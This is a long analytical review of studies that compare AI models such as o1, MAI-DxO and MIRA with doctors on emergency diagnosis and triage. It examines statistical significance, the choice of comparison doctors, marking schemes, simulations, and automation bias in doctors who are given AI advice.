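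Brodeur and colleagues emphasise that o1's lead was widest at triage, when the least information was available. Their counts support this only weakly. In the preprint, o1's lead over the first internist shrank from nine patients at triage to seven after the emergency physician's evaluation and three at admission. Its lead over the second internist at the same stages was 14, 15 and nine. o1 was also least accurate at triage, so a wide lead there doesn't mean that the model is at its best with little information. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 vignettes and found that differential diagnosis was consistently the models' weakest step.

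Critics have understated o1's lead over the doctors. At admission, o1 beat the first internist by 62 patients to 60, but it beat the second by nine patients, as large a lead as it had over the first internist at triage. allenlimd's claim that o1 and the doctors were equivalent at admission is therefore reasonable only for the first internist.

In the preprint, o1 and GPT-4o both consistently outperformed the doctors, and o1 did better than GPT-4o. Training a model to reason in steps may therefore have widened the lead over these doctors, but GPT-4o, an ordinary LLM, was already ahead of them.

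### What a paired comparison adds

The intervals in the table overlap a good deal. If o1 and the first internist had each seen a separate group of 76 patients, it would be reasonable to conclude that the differences are just noise. A gap of 12 percentage points between two groups of that size would arise by chance about 13% of the time even if o1 and the internist were equally good.

But o1 and the doctors assessed the same patients, so a paired test can compare them, like the one the team used for the New England Journal cases. The test counts only the patients on whom one succeeded and the other failed.

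The preprint doesn't report that split or any test of the differences between o1 and the doctors. At triage, o1 finished nine patients ahead of the first internist. If it won nine of the split cases and lost none, the p-value would be 0.004. If it won 13 and lost four, the p-value would be just under 0.05, and if it won 15 and lost six, about 0.08. So its lead over this internist is significant only if the two split on 17 patients or fewer. allenlimd writes that the difference is "no longer" significant at admission, which implies that it was significant at triage, but doesn't give a p-value for either.

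o1's lead over the second internist is safer. The lead was 13 patients, which would be statistically significant even if there were as many as 37 patients whom only one of the two diagnosed correctly. That is about the number to expect if o1's successes were unrelated to the doctor's. They must have been related, because easy patients are easy for both, so the actual number was probably lower.

The split would also show how useful o1 might be. Rodman told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the most obvious use for the technology is to catch errors before they happen, by noticing when a doctor may be heading in the wrong direction. For that purpose, overall accuracy matters less than how often the model has the answer when the doctor doesn't. Splits of 15 to six and nine to none would both give 67.1% accuracy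 for o1 and 55.3% for the first internist. With a split of 15 to six, o1 would have supplied the diagnosis for 15 of the 34 patients the internist got wrong, but lacked it for six the internist got right, and a doctor who trusted it might have been led astray. With a split of nine to none, o1 would have supplied the diagnosis for only nine of the 34, but it would have had the diagnosis for every patient the internist got right.

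Intervals of this kind reflect the uncertainty from sampling only 76 patients, but not the uncertainty from testing only two internists. At admission, the two internists' scores differed by seven patients, which is more than the gap between o1 and the better internist. Another pair might have done noticeably better or worse. Each internist also had to write hundreds of lists of diagnoses for patients they would never treat, and doctors may try harder when the patient is in front of them.

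A more natural comparison might have been with the doctors and nurses who saw these patients. The triage record contained the nurse's presumptive diagnosis and the later notes the treating doctors' assessments, but the preprint doesn't score either. Grading them would show whether o1 added anything to what the staff already thought, without needing new patients.

### Internists in place of emergency physicians

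The day after Science published the study, Kristen Panthagani, who was finishing a combined emergency medicine residency and research fellowship, posted a critique of the coverage titled *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (2026). Panthagani pointed out that the headlines were based on a comparison with two physicians, neither of whom was an emergency doctor. Emergency physicians regularly see patients at triage and have far more practice at listing possible diagnoses from very little information. NPR and TechCrunch both changed their headlines. NPR also issued a correction, and TechCrunch added some of Panthagani's comments.

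Panthagani also saw a possible effect of specialty in the results. The internists fell behind at the two points where emergency doctors usually take the lead, and caught up at admission, the stage internists know best. This could be right, though the second internist didn't fully catch up. A simpler explanation is that everyone's scores converge as other people's conclusions accumulate in the record. Only a test that includes emergency physicians could distinguish between these explanations.

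*Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians* (2025) offers a little evidence from elsewhere. It compared expert physicians with three older OpenAI models on emergency department cases. The physicians named the right diagnosis in 92% of cases and the models in 97% to 99%, but the study found no clear evidence that the models diagnose better. The cases were probably too easy to reveal differences between good and very good diagnosticians, since all the scores were close to the maximum. Still, the result gives no reason to think that emergency physicians would have beaten o1 comfortably.

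The preprint's list of limitations doesn't mention the internists' specialty. The best defence of comparing o1 with internists is probably the study's purpose, which Rodman described to Narang as checking that the models' diagnostic performance is "not just an artifact" of vignettes and holds up with real clinical data. o1's 51 successes out of 76 are relevant to that claim whoever the comparison doctors were. But the preprint went further and described o1 as outperforming "expert physicians" in an emergency department, which many readers would take to mean experts in emergency medicine.

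### Diagnosis and triage

o1 didn't decide how urgently anyone needed a doctor, and the nurse's urgency rating was part of the material it read. The experiment also had no effect on anyone's care, as Smithsonian magazine noted. Some coverage wrongly described it as a test of triage in live practice. Harvard Magazine wrote that the model had proved it could conduct real-world triage, and that the researchers had assessed it in a live clinical setting. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Delivers More Accurate ER Diagnoses Than Doctors, Harvard Study Finds* refers to more accurate triage decisions.

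The press release added to the confusion. According to Gustavo Carneiro's comments to the Science Media Centre, its first sentence described the model as having outperformed human doctors in "emergency room decisions". Carneiro thought the paper was otherwise excellent but called this description too optimistic, because the model only listed diagnoses as a second opinion and did not manage patients or make decisions in real time.

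Panthagani's deeper objection is that a doctor can do the job properly and still score badly on this measure. An emergency doctor's main aim at first is to find out whether the patient has something that could kill them. If the doctor can list only five diagnoses for a patient with chest pain, they will fill the list with dangerous ones such as a heart attack, even if heartburn is more likely. If it turns out to be heartburn, the list scores badly. Panthagani would prefer to know how often a model misses a deadly diagnosis. A model could be more accurate overall because it does well on common, harmless complaints, and still be worse at triage.

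This criticism of the measure seems right, but it complicates the complaint about internists. If emergency doctors deliberately list unlikely but dangerous conditions, they might have scored lower than the internists did, and o1's lead would have grown. Testing emergency doctors would therefore have settled little without a different scoring method. The scoring problem may also be less severe in this sample than among typical emergency patients. The hospital had admitted every patient, so their final diagnoses were probably serious more often than usual, and a list of dangerous conditions would have included the correct diagnosis more often.

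The authors largely accept the point, having acknowledged in the preprint that emergency decisions often turn on things other than the exact diagnosis. When Rodman discusses how hospitals might use the technology, the proposals are narrower than the headlines. Harvard Magazine quotes Rodman on a system that would run in the background over patients' records and look for missed diagnoses, and on second opinions, which generally improve care when they come from human colleagues. Ewen Harrison of the University of Edinburgh told the Science Media Centre that the models are starting to look like useful second-opinion tools, particularly for widening the range of diagnoses that a doctor considers. (Harrison and the study's senior authors are all editors at the journal NEJM AI.)

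Panthagani also objected that o1 depended on the emergency team to interview the patients, examine them and choose their tests. Rodman agrees. He told Narang that the models are very good at combining information that a physician has gathered from other sources, but not at examining a patient, hearing the hesitation in a voice or phoning around for more details. This especially limits what the triage result shows, since o1 could do well from a nurse's note partly because an experienced nurse had picked out the important facts.

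### The patients behind the average

Every patient in the experiment was ill enough to be admitted to a medical ward or intensive care. The sample leaves out patients who were sent home from the emergency department or went to a surgical ward. A system working at triage would have to read everybody's notes, because no one yet knows which patients the hospital will admit. Most importantly, the sample can't show how o1 would have assessed patients whom doctors wrongly sent home. If the doctor had missed Ruth's clot as well and discharged her with antibiotics, she couldn't have been in the study, even though she would have been one of the patients whom a second opinion could help most.

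All 76 patients also came from one teaching hospital, which Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield described to the Science Media Centre as a single elite academic centre. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London called the evaluation exemplary, but thought that a model's success on Boston cases is little evidence of how it would do with a 78-year-old with a head injury in London. Faisal leads a project to build a European medical model, so he has an interest in the argument. But hospitals do differ in their patients and in how fully their staff write notes, and o1 had only the notes. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that performance could vary with the diagnosis, patient characteristics and location.

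Xing also complained that the study doesn't analyze where or for whom the model fails. Its errors might be concentrated among elderly patients, people who don't speak English or people with unusual symptoms, and the average accuracy wouldn't show it. The team could publish a description of the 25 patients whom o1 missed at triage, which might reveal a dangerous pattern, but the sample is too small to measure one properly. Suppose 15 of the 76 patients didn't speak English, and o1 succeeded with eight of them. Its accuracy for that group would be 53%, with a 95% interval from about 30% to 75%, which is compatible with both a serious failure and no problem.

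Finding out would require much larger studies in several hospitals, which the researchers want. Peter Brodeur told the health technology outlet DHI that the team now has the feasibility data to study the models prospectively, including how they interact with physicians.

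## How does AI do when it must gather information or judge urgency?

AI systems that choose their own questions and tests have diagnosed cases more accurately than doctors doing the same exercise, though only in simulations. Microsoft's system solved about 83% of a set of difficult published cases, compared with about 36% for generalist doctors. AI has done less well at judging urgency. When researchers in Thessaloniki gave seven models the triage notes of 39,375 emergency patients, the best models agreed only moderately with the physicians who had seen those patients.

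Both results are relevant to the Perspective's warning that evaluations based on written cases miss much of clinical work. o1 relied on the questions and tests that emergency staff had chosen. A system that chooses its own questions and tests does more of a doctor's job and can make more kinds of mistakes.

### Microsoft's simulated panel

Microsoft published its results for the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) had described an earlier version in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 clinicopathological conferences, published between 2017 and 2025, into exercises that a doctor or an AI works through step by step.

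Each exercise begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The player can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single final diagnosis. An LLM called the Gatekeeper holds the full case and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it specifically, so it refuses a request for "blood work". If the published case doesn't mention a test, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Another LLM, the Judge, scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

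If Ruth's case were in the set, the player might at first learn only that she was breathless and had a chest ache. The Gatekeeper would mention the flight if the player asked about travel, and the swollen calf if the player asked to examine her legs. The exercise tests whether an AI asks for the right information, but not whether it would itself notice the swelling.

MAI-DxO has one LLM play five doctors:

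- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses and revises it after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that best separate the leading diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and proposes tests that could disprove it.
- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests where they would do as well, and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to help.
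- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a structured debate, the panel asks more questions, orders tests or, if it is confident enough, gives its diagnosis.

字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the Science paper, describes a patient with weak legs, repeated falls, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 on its own ordered a series of tests for nerve disorders and never found the cause. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet low in fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy. In an example from 2025, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model suspected antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests,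 and confirmed the diagnosis for $795. Microsoft's researchers picked these examples, so they show how MAI-DxO can help but not how often it does.

### Accuracy and test costs

The comparison with doctors has become fairer since 2025. Nori and colleagues originally tested 21 generalists on the 56 most recent cases, and the doctors got 19.9% right. The researchers told them not to use search engines or other online sources because the published answers are online. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that this denied doctors the textbooks and colleagues they rely on in ordinary practice. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), doctors in the Science version could use textbooks and the internet, and they scored about 36%.

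That figure is believable, because the internists whom McDuff and colleagues tested with reference works scored 44% on similar cases, even though they could read the whole case and list ten diagnoses. But the doctors in Microsoft's comparison were generalists working alone. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), another Chinese report, points out that specialists or teams usually handle such patients, and Microsoft tested neither.

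The 2025 results show what the panel adds to the underlying model:

| | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists without reference works | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

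o3 was already far ahead of the doctors without any panel. Adding one, with no budget limit, raised its accuracy by about three points, which was not a statistically significant gain, but cut its costs by 40%. Weaker models gained more accuracy. IT之家 reports a similar pattern in Science, where better underlying models accounted for much of the improvement and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best.

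The panel seems to help a strong model mainly by limiting the tests it orders. Without the panel, o3 ordered tests freely, much as o1-preview did for the patient with Crohn disease. Telling a model to weigh the cost of each test appears to reduce testing without making the model less accurate.

Microsoft now says MAI-DxO's costs are a third to a half of the doctors', according to IT之家. The cheapest version in the table saved only about 19%. The larger saving could come from better models, or from doctors ordering more tests once they could look things up. The costs are rough estimates. In 2025 the researchers counted each visit as $300 and took test prices from one large American health system's 2023 list.

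### What the simulation leaves out

The largest gap is that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a trivial complaint. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore couldn't measure false alarms. A doctor who thinks of scurvy when a patient has sore gums is usually wrong, and a system tuned to rare diseases might order many unnecessary tests in an ordinary clinic. The price of a biopsy also leaves out the pain, the risk of complications and the wait for a result.

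Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, told Reuters that "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." MAI-DxO still starts with a short summary, and the Gatekeeper answers its questions clearly in clinical language. Real patients forget things and contradict themselves, and some might withhold relevant facts, such as having drunk hand sanitiser.

Leaked answers probably don't explain the result. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. But the Gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis when it invents test results, so they may fit the diagnosis more neatly than real results would. Memorisation is also harder to dismiss than it was in 2025, when MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 newest cases as on older ones, and most of the newest cases had appeared after the models' training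 data ended. GPT-5.5 is much newer and may have been trained on more of them.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO also scored 80% on a separate set of emergency department cases. IT之家 gives this as 1.7 times the doctors' accuracy, which implies the doctors scored about 47%. This result is in some ways more useful than the headline figure because the cases involved common reasons for an emergency visit, though it too came from a simulation. Microsoft and Beth Israel next plan to test the system's triage of patients in emergency waiting rooms, according to Reuters.

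### An agent working through hospital records

In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Nature, June 2026), Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues tested MIRA, an AI agent that works in a simulated hospital record system. Besides diagnosing, MIRA interviews a patient by chat, requests an examination, orders tests, prescribes drugs, books operations and admits the patient. MIRA runs on GPT-4o and uses o1-preview for planning. Another LLM plays the patient, using only the history in a real patient's notes.

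The 574 cases came from MIMIC-IV, a research database of Beth Israel records from 2008 to 2019. Every patient had one of eight conditions, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, the clot that Ruth had. MIRA's diagnosis matched the hospital's in 88.9% of cases overall, with rates ranging from 98.6% for appendicitis to 72.4% for pneumonia.

Ferber and colleagues then compared MIRA with two groups of doctors on 311 of the cases. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% correctly, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified doctors and 71.1% for a mixed group of four residents and two board-certified doctors. MIRA correctly diagnosed 30 more patients than the board-certified group. If the two were equally good at diagnosis, the probability of a gap that large would be about 3 in 10,000, based on a paired test.

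However, the exercise may not have shown the doctors at their best. The board-certified doctors requested a physical examination for 87.8% of patients, compared with 97.1% for MIRA. Doctors probably wouldn't skip the examination that often when facing someone with severe abdominal pain. They also ordered 28% of the blood tests in the original records, while MIRA ordered 51%. The researchers had removed the standard panels that doctors normally order, so everyone had to choose blood tests one at a time from a list of 246, which is tedious for a person but not for software.

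As in the o1 experiment, the comparison included no specialists in emergency medicine, because the doctors were German and Germany has no separate specialty for it. Ferber and colleagues chose the mixed group to reflect how German emergency departments are staffed. This is a reasonable standard, but it does not answer Panthagani's objection.

The task was also easier because the researchers kept only patients whose emergency department diagnosis matched the final one. If a doctor had admitted Ruth with suspected pneumonia and found the clot two days later, she would not have qualified. The test also left out people with vague complaints or several illnesses at once, who are common in emergency departments.

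In a smaller experiment, Ferber and colleagues constructed 80 cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism to test a decision closer to urgency, whether to admit the patient or send them home. MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed it and nine of the 42 who could have gone home. Admitting a patient unnecessarily is a better mistake than sending home one who needs admission, but with only 38 such patients, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 8%.

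The researchers also tested whether changing features of the simulated patients affected MIRA's accuracy. Changing the patient's sex lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points across 80 cases. The drop was not statistically significant after a correction for testing six such changes, and Ferber and colleagues describe MIRA's performance as stable. I think that description is too generous, because the data are also compatible with a drop of 17 points. A larger test could show whether the effect is real.

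### Why 21 models seemed to fail at early diagnosis

Rao and colleagues, writing in JAMA Network Open in April 2026, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from 29 vignettes. The models usually got the final diagnosis right, but on questions about the early differential they often failed more than 80% of the time. The 21 models included o1, so a weaker model does not explain the contrast with o1's success in the emergency experiment.

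Most of the difference between the results probably comes from how answers were marked. In the emergency experiment, a list of diagnoses passed if any one of them was a good match. Rao and colleagues used questions with several correct options, and counted an answer as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. If a model listed a clot, pneumonia and heart failure for Ruth, it would pass the first test, but it would fail the second if the answer key also included a heart attack.

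All-or-nothing marking can make a fairly good performance look very poor. If a model judges each of a question's ten options correctly 85% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will fail the whole question about 80% of the time. Something like this seems to have happened, because the models' overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%, and in a regression, scores on differential questions were only about eight points lower than scores on questions about testing.

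The study's own summary measure, the PrIME-LLM score, is also less informative than it looks. Rao and colleagues plot a model's accuracy in five areas (differential diagnosis, testing, final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous reasoning) on a five-sided chart, and measure how much of the chart the resulting shape fills. If the five accuracies are *a* to *e*, in order around the chart, the score works out as:

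(*ab* + *bc* + *cd* + *de* + *ea*) / 5

The PrIME-LLM score is meant to reward balance, but its formula mostly squares the accuracy. A model that scores 0.9 in every area gets 0.81, and one that scores 0.8 gets 0.64, so a gap of 10 points grows to 17. A model with 0.9 in four areas and 0.6 in the fifth gets 0.70, almost the same as a model with 0.84 in all five. The score ranked the models in nearly the same order as plain accuracy did. Grok 4 got 0.78 and Gemini 1.5 Flash got 0.64.

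Two more choices limit the comparison with the o1 results. The researchers left the reasoning setting off in every model that had one, which probably held back some of the newer models. They also tested no doctors, so we can't tell from this study whether physicians would have passed more than 20% of the differential questions under the same rules.

Rao and colleagues interpret the failures as models settling too early on a single answer. That may be true, but a model also fails if it lists too many possibilities, and the failure rate combines both errors. Still, the study tested whether lists were complete, which the o1 experiment didn't. Completeness matters for the deadly diagnoses that concerned Panthagani. The models' weakness at producing complete lists is a real finding, even if the size of the failure rate isn't very informative.

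### Urgency ratings in Thessaloniki

Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, directly tested how well AI models judge urgency. They used the records of 39,375 patients who came to AHEPA University General Hospital between June 2024 and July 2025. A group of 25 physicians had rated the patients on arrival using the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent. The researchers gave seven models each patient's age and symptoms, plus vital signs and level of consciousness where staff had recorded them, and asked for a rating.

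They compared the ratings using weighted kappa, on which 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. Larger disagreements count more, with a two-level difference counting four times as much as a one-level difference.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Exact agreement | Average difference in level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | 59.4% | −0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% | −0.38 |
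| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% | −0.46 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 | 36.7% | −0.67 |
| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 | 34.2% | −0.74 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% | −0.26 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% | −0.15 |

Every model, on average, rated patients as more urgent than the physicians had, as shown by the negative numbers in the last column. A model with such an average can still dangerously underrate the urgency of some patients. When asked separately which patients needed admission, GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than a quarter of those the physicians had admitted. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on that question, correctly identifying about 75% of the patients who were admitted and about 76% of those who were not.

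Claude Sonnet 4 was also much better at choosing a clinic for eye problems than at recognising which patients belonged in the shock room (for the most critically ill) or the fast track (for minor complaints). A model can often match symptoms to a specialty from the words alone, but judging severity depends more on signs such as blood pressure and on how ill the person looks.

These results are weak evidence that the models were wrong, because Nedos and colleagues scored them against physicians' ratings and didn't follow the patients to find out who had judged better. The physicians could also see and examine the patients, while the models had only the notes. Clinicians also disagree with each other about urgency. In *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage*, an earlier study of GPT-4, three nurses' agreement with a senior physician gave kappas of only 0.20 to 0.30, and GPT-4's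 gave 0.10. Those kappas are weighted differently from the Thessaloniki ones, so the two sets can't be compared directly. But they suggest that a second physician reading the same notes might also have fallen well short of perfect agreement. Having more physicians rate a sample of the notes would show how much of the gap is due to the models.

These results are evidence against letting the models triage patients alone. The best model disagreed with the physicians on about 40% of patients, and models that sound equally competent to a user behaved very differently. MIRA's cautious admission decisions look better, perhaps because it could request vital signs and test results. It was also tested on only two conditions, with complete information.

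### Images and sound

MAI-DxO's published cases and MIRA both required little looking or listening. In the MAI-DxO cases, the Gatekeeper answered in words, and MIRA worked largely from written findings, including radiology reports.

*Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026) came closer to the supervised tests with visual and audio data that Cornelisse asked for. A model managed four acute cases in a medical simulation, interpreting text, sound and images as each case unfolded. The researchers compared it with more than 14,000 attempts by medical students and with an expert emergency physician. The model stabilised patients and solved complex cases, and the researchers judged it a competent virtual physician. This is encouraging, but four cases are too few to show how reliable the model is, and the sounds and images in a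 teaching simulation are probably clearer than those in a crowded emergency department.

Rao and colleagues also compared questions that came with images, such as chest X-rays and heart tracings, with questions that didn't. Seven of the 18 models did significantly better on the questions with images, and the rest showed no significant difference. Gemini 3.0 Pro, one of the seven, scored nine percentage points higher on them. But the two sets contained different questions, and those with images may have been easier, so the result doesn't show that the images helped. Asking the same questions with the images removed would show how much they helped.

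The same problem affects *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists’ Diagnostic Performance*, a 2026 study of 127 brain tumours. It gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the MRI scans together with a structured radiology report, so a correct diagnosis might have come from the report alone. The evidence is therefore much thinner for images than for text, and thinner still for sound.

### How old the o1-preview results were

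OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, 19 months before the Perspective appeared. The model's scores on the written cases therefore better reflect what AI could do in late 2024 than what it could do in 2026.

Newer models have almost certainly improved at diagnosis from text. o1-preview, given full write-ups and allowed to name many conditions, listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of its New England Journal cases. o3, released by OpenAI in April 2025, scored 78.6% in Microsoft's exercise, where it had to gather the information itself and commit to one diagnosis. The cases and the marking differed, but o3 had the harder task. Rao and colleagues also found that newer models generally scored higher than older ones from the same company.

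The doubts about the study's comparison doctors and marking schemes would also apply to a newer model's scores. A newer model doesn't necessarily judge urgency better, either. GPT-5 came out almost a year after o1-preview, but in the Thessaloniki study both of its versions agreed with the physicians less than DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude did.

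## Do doctors make better decisions with AI support?

On written cases, doctors who can consult an LLM diagnose slightly more accurately on average than doctors who can't, and some AI tools also save time. There is still no good evidence that patients end up healthier. In a randomised trial of 9,691 patients in Kenya, clinicians with AI support wrote better treatment plans, but treatment failures didn't fall significantly.

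These results are more relevant to the Perspective than comparisons of AI against doctors, because the article presents AI mainly as support for clinicians and calls for randomised trials. In such a trial, access to the AI is assigned at random, so the groups should otherwise be similar.

### Three comparisons

A full test needs to compare the three groups Cornelisse asked for: clinicians alone, AI alone, and clinicians with AI. Knowing how the first two perform isn't enough to predict how the third will.

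The Beth Israel emergency patients can illustrate this. At triage, o1 was right about 51 of the 76 patients and the first internist about 42. One split that fits those totals has only o1 right about 15 patients and only the internist right about six. If the internist had then seen o1's answers, the number of correct diagnoses would have been:

42 + 15*g* − 6*h*

Here *g* is the share of o1's 15 useful corrections that the internist accepts, and *h* is the share of the internist's six correct answers that they replace with a wrong one from o1. An internist who always deferred to o1 would get 51, the same as o1. One who always recognized the right answer would get 57, better than either alone, and one who always chose wrongly would get 36, worse than either alone. An internist who accepted 80% of the good corrections and 20% of the bad ones would get about 53.

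Neither *g* nor *h* can be calculated from the separate scores, because both depend on how well the doctor judges the AI's advice. The formula also simplifies real use, where a doctor might ask a poor question and get a poor answer or, while reading the AI's reasons, think of a diagnosis that neither had listed.

### The GPT-4 trials

Two trials from the same team, which included researchers from Stanford, Beth Israel and the University of Virginia, made all three comparisons. Both randomly assigned doctors either to use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, or to use the usual resources alone. The doctors had an hour to work through as many cases as they could. These were the median scores:

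| | Doctors with usual resources | Doctors with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management | 34% | 41% | 42% |

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 doctors in late 2023 on the six unpublished diagnostic cases on which o1-preview later scored 97%. After adjustment for differences between doctors and between cases, doctors scored 2 points higher with GPT-4 than without it (95% confidence interval −4 to 8).

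This trial is weak evidence that GPT-4 doesn't help doctors, though people often cite it to support that claim. The team designed it to detect a difference of 8 points, so it would probably have missed a real benefit of 3 or 4. *Augmentation or erosion* likewise notes that the confidence interval rules out a large benefit but doesn't show that the two groups were equivalent.

It is harder to explain why doctors with GPT-4 did so much worse than GPT-4 alone. At least 22 of the 25 doctors given GPT-4 used it, and the researchers kept no transcripts for the other three. Prompting may be part of the reason. The researchers refined their own prompt before testing GPT-4 alone, while the doctors wrote theirs without help, and nine of the 25 had previously used an LLM once at most. Doctors who used LLMs more than monthly gained an estimated 5 points from GPT-4 and the others an estimated zero, but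 both estimates are too uncertain to show a real difference.

The marking probably matters too, because graders gave points for every part of the answer, and a model fills in every part. A doctor might read GPT-4's answer, realise that the patient has a clot, and still lose marks for listing only one finding against pneumonia. On the final diagnosis alone, the odds of being at least partly right were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4 (confidence interval 0.9 to 4.0). That difference isn't statistically significant, but the effect could still be more useful than the 2-point gain suggests.

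The management trial had a clearer result. In its preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), doctors with GPT-4 scored an average of 6.5 points higher than those without it (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case. Goh and colleagues suggest that consulting GPT-4 may have given doctors a "time out" to think more about the patient's circumstances.

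The mark scheme gives credit for thoroughness, though, which is as much a problem here as it was for o1-preview's results. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that the GPT-4 group might have scored better just by writing more. The 6.5-point difference could reflect better decisions, longer answers or both, and the trial can't separate the two effects.

The two trials don't establish that AI helps doctors with management but not with diagnosis. Their results could differ because of the tasks, the information available, the scoring or the way the doctors used the model, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review of research on doctors who use LLMs. The trials' confidence intervals also overlap, so the true effects might be similar.

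### Did the doctors just defer to GPT-4?

In the management trial, doctors using GPT-4 scored 41% and GPT-4 alone scored 42%. Wei Xing told the Science Media Centre that this suggests doctors may unconsciously defer to the AI's answer instead of thinking independently.

That could be true, but similar averages don't show it. Suppose a mark scheme has 100 points. A doctor working alone earns 34, and GPT-4 earns 42, of which 17 are for things the doctor also wrote and 25 are for things the doctor missed. A doctor who copied GPT-4's answer would score 42. A doctor who kept all their own ideas and adopted eight of the 25 new points would also score 42, despite ignoring about two-thirds of what GPT-4 added.

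The averages are also too imprecise to show that GPT-4 alone and the assisted doctors performed equally well. GPT-4 alone gave only 25 answers, five for each case, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 7 points in the doctors' favour to 9 points in GPT-4's.

The other evidence weakly suggests that doctors did not simply copy GPT-4's answers. Copying would probably not have taken two extra minutes per case, although reading a long answer does take time. In the diagnosis trial, GPT-4 alone scored 92% with the researchers' prompts, while doctors using it scored 76%. Doctors who deferred to it completely should have scored well above 76%, unless their prompts were much worse than the researchers'. If anything, the doctors in that trial seem to have relied on GPT-4 too little.

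Researchers could help settle this by checking the saved transcripts to see which items appeared in GPT-4's reply before the doctor wrote them down, and what the doctor did with GPT-4's mistakes. In the management trial, they would need to mark the mistakes separately, because the original scoring gave zero both to doctors who adopted a bad suggestion and to those who left it out.

Researchers have since tried to improve how doctors and AI work together. *From Tool to Teammate*, prompted by the diagnosis trial, reports a randomised trial of a version of GPT-4 set up to collaborate with doctors on diagnosis. The AI gave the first opinion in one group and the second opinion in the other. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, according to *AI Consilium*, but the trial didn't show that a doctor and the AI together were better than the AI alone. The result supports the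 idea that the tool's design held doctors back in the diagnosis trial, but it doesn't yet show that doctors can add much to the AI's answers on written cases.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is easiest to study when researchers know in advance which advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* used this approach to compare doctors whose LLM advice included errors with doctors whose advice was error-free. All the doctors had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the LLM.

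The control group scored 84.9%, and errors in the AI's advice lowered the other group's scores by 14 percentage points, according to Patel's newsletter AI-Rx. The other group's accuracy on the leading diagnosis was 18.3 points lower. These are large effects, given that the doctors had learned about the AI's weaknesses and were free to ignore its advice.

Both groups had AI, so Patel is wrong to describe the 14-point drop as a result of "AI exposure". Suppose Ruth has a clot, but two doctors would each diagnose pneumonia on their own. If error-free advice tells one doctor that she has a clot and faulty advice tells the other that she has pneumonia, the faulty advice hasn't misled the second doctor, who has only missed out on the help that the first one got. The 14 points therefore combine the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice, and only a third group without AI could separate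 them.

Two studies of AI for examining tissue samples come closer to measuring the harm, because they recorded what the experts thought without the AI. Neither tested a chatbot. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, so the AI's advice left the experts slightly worse off on this measure. Time pressure didn't make the harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

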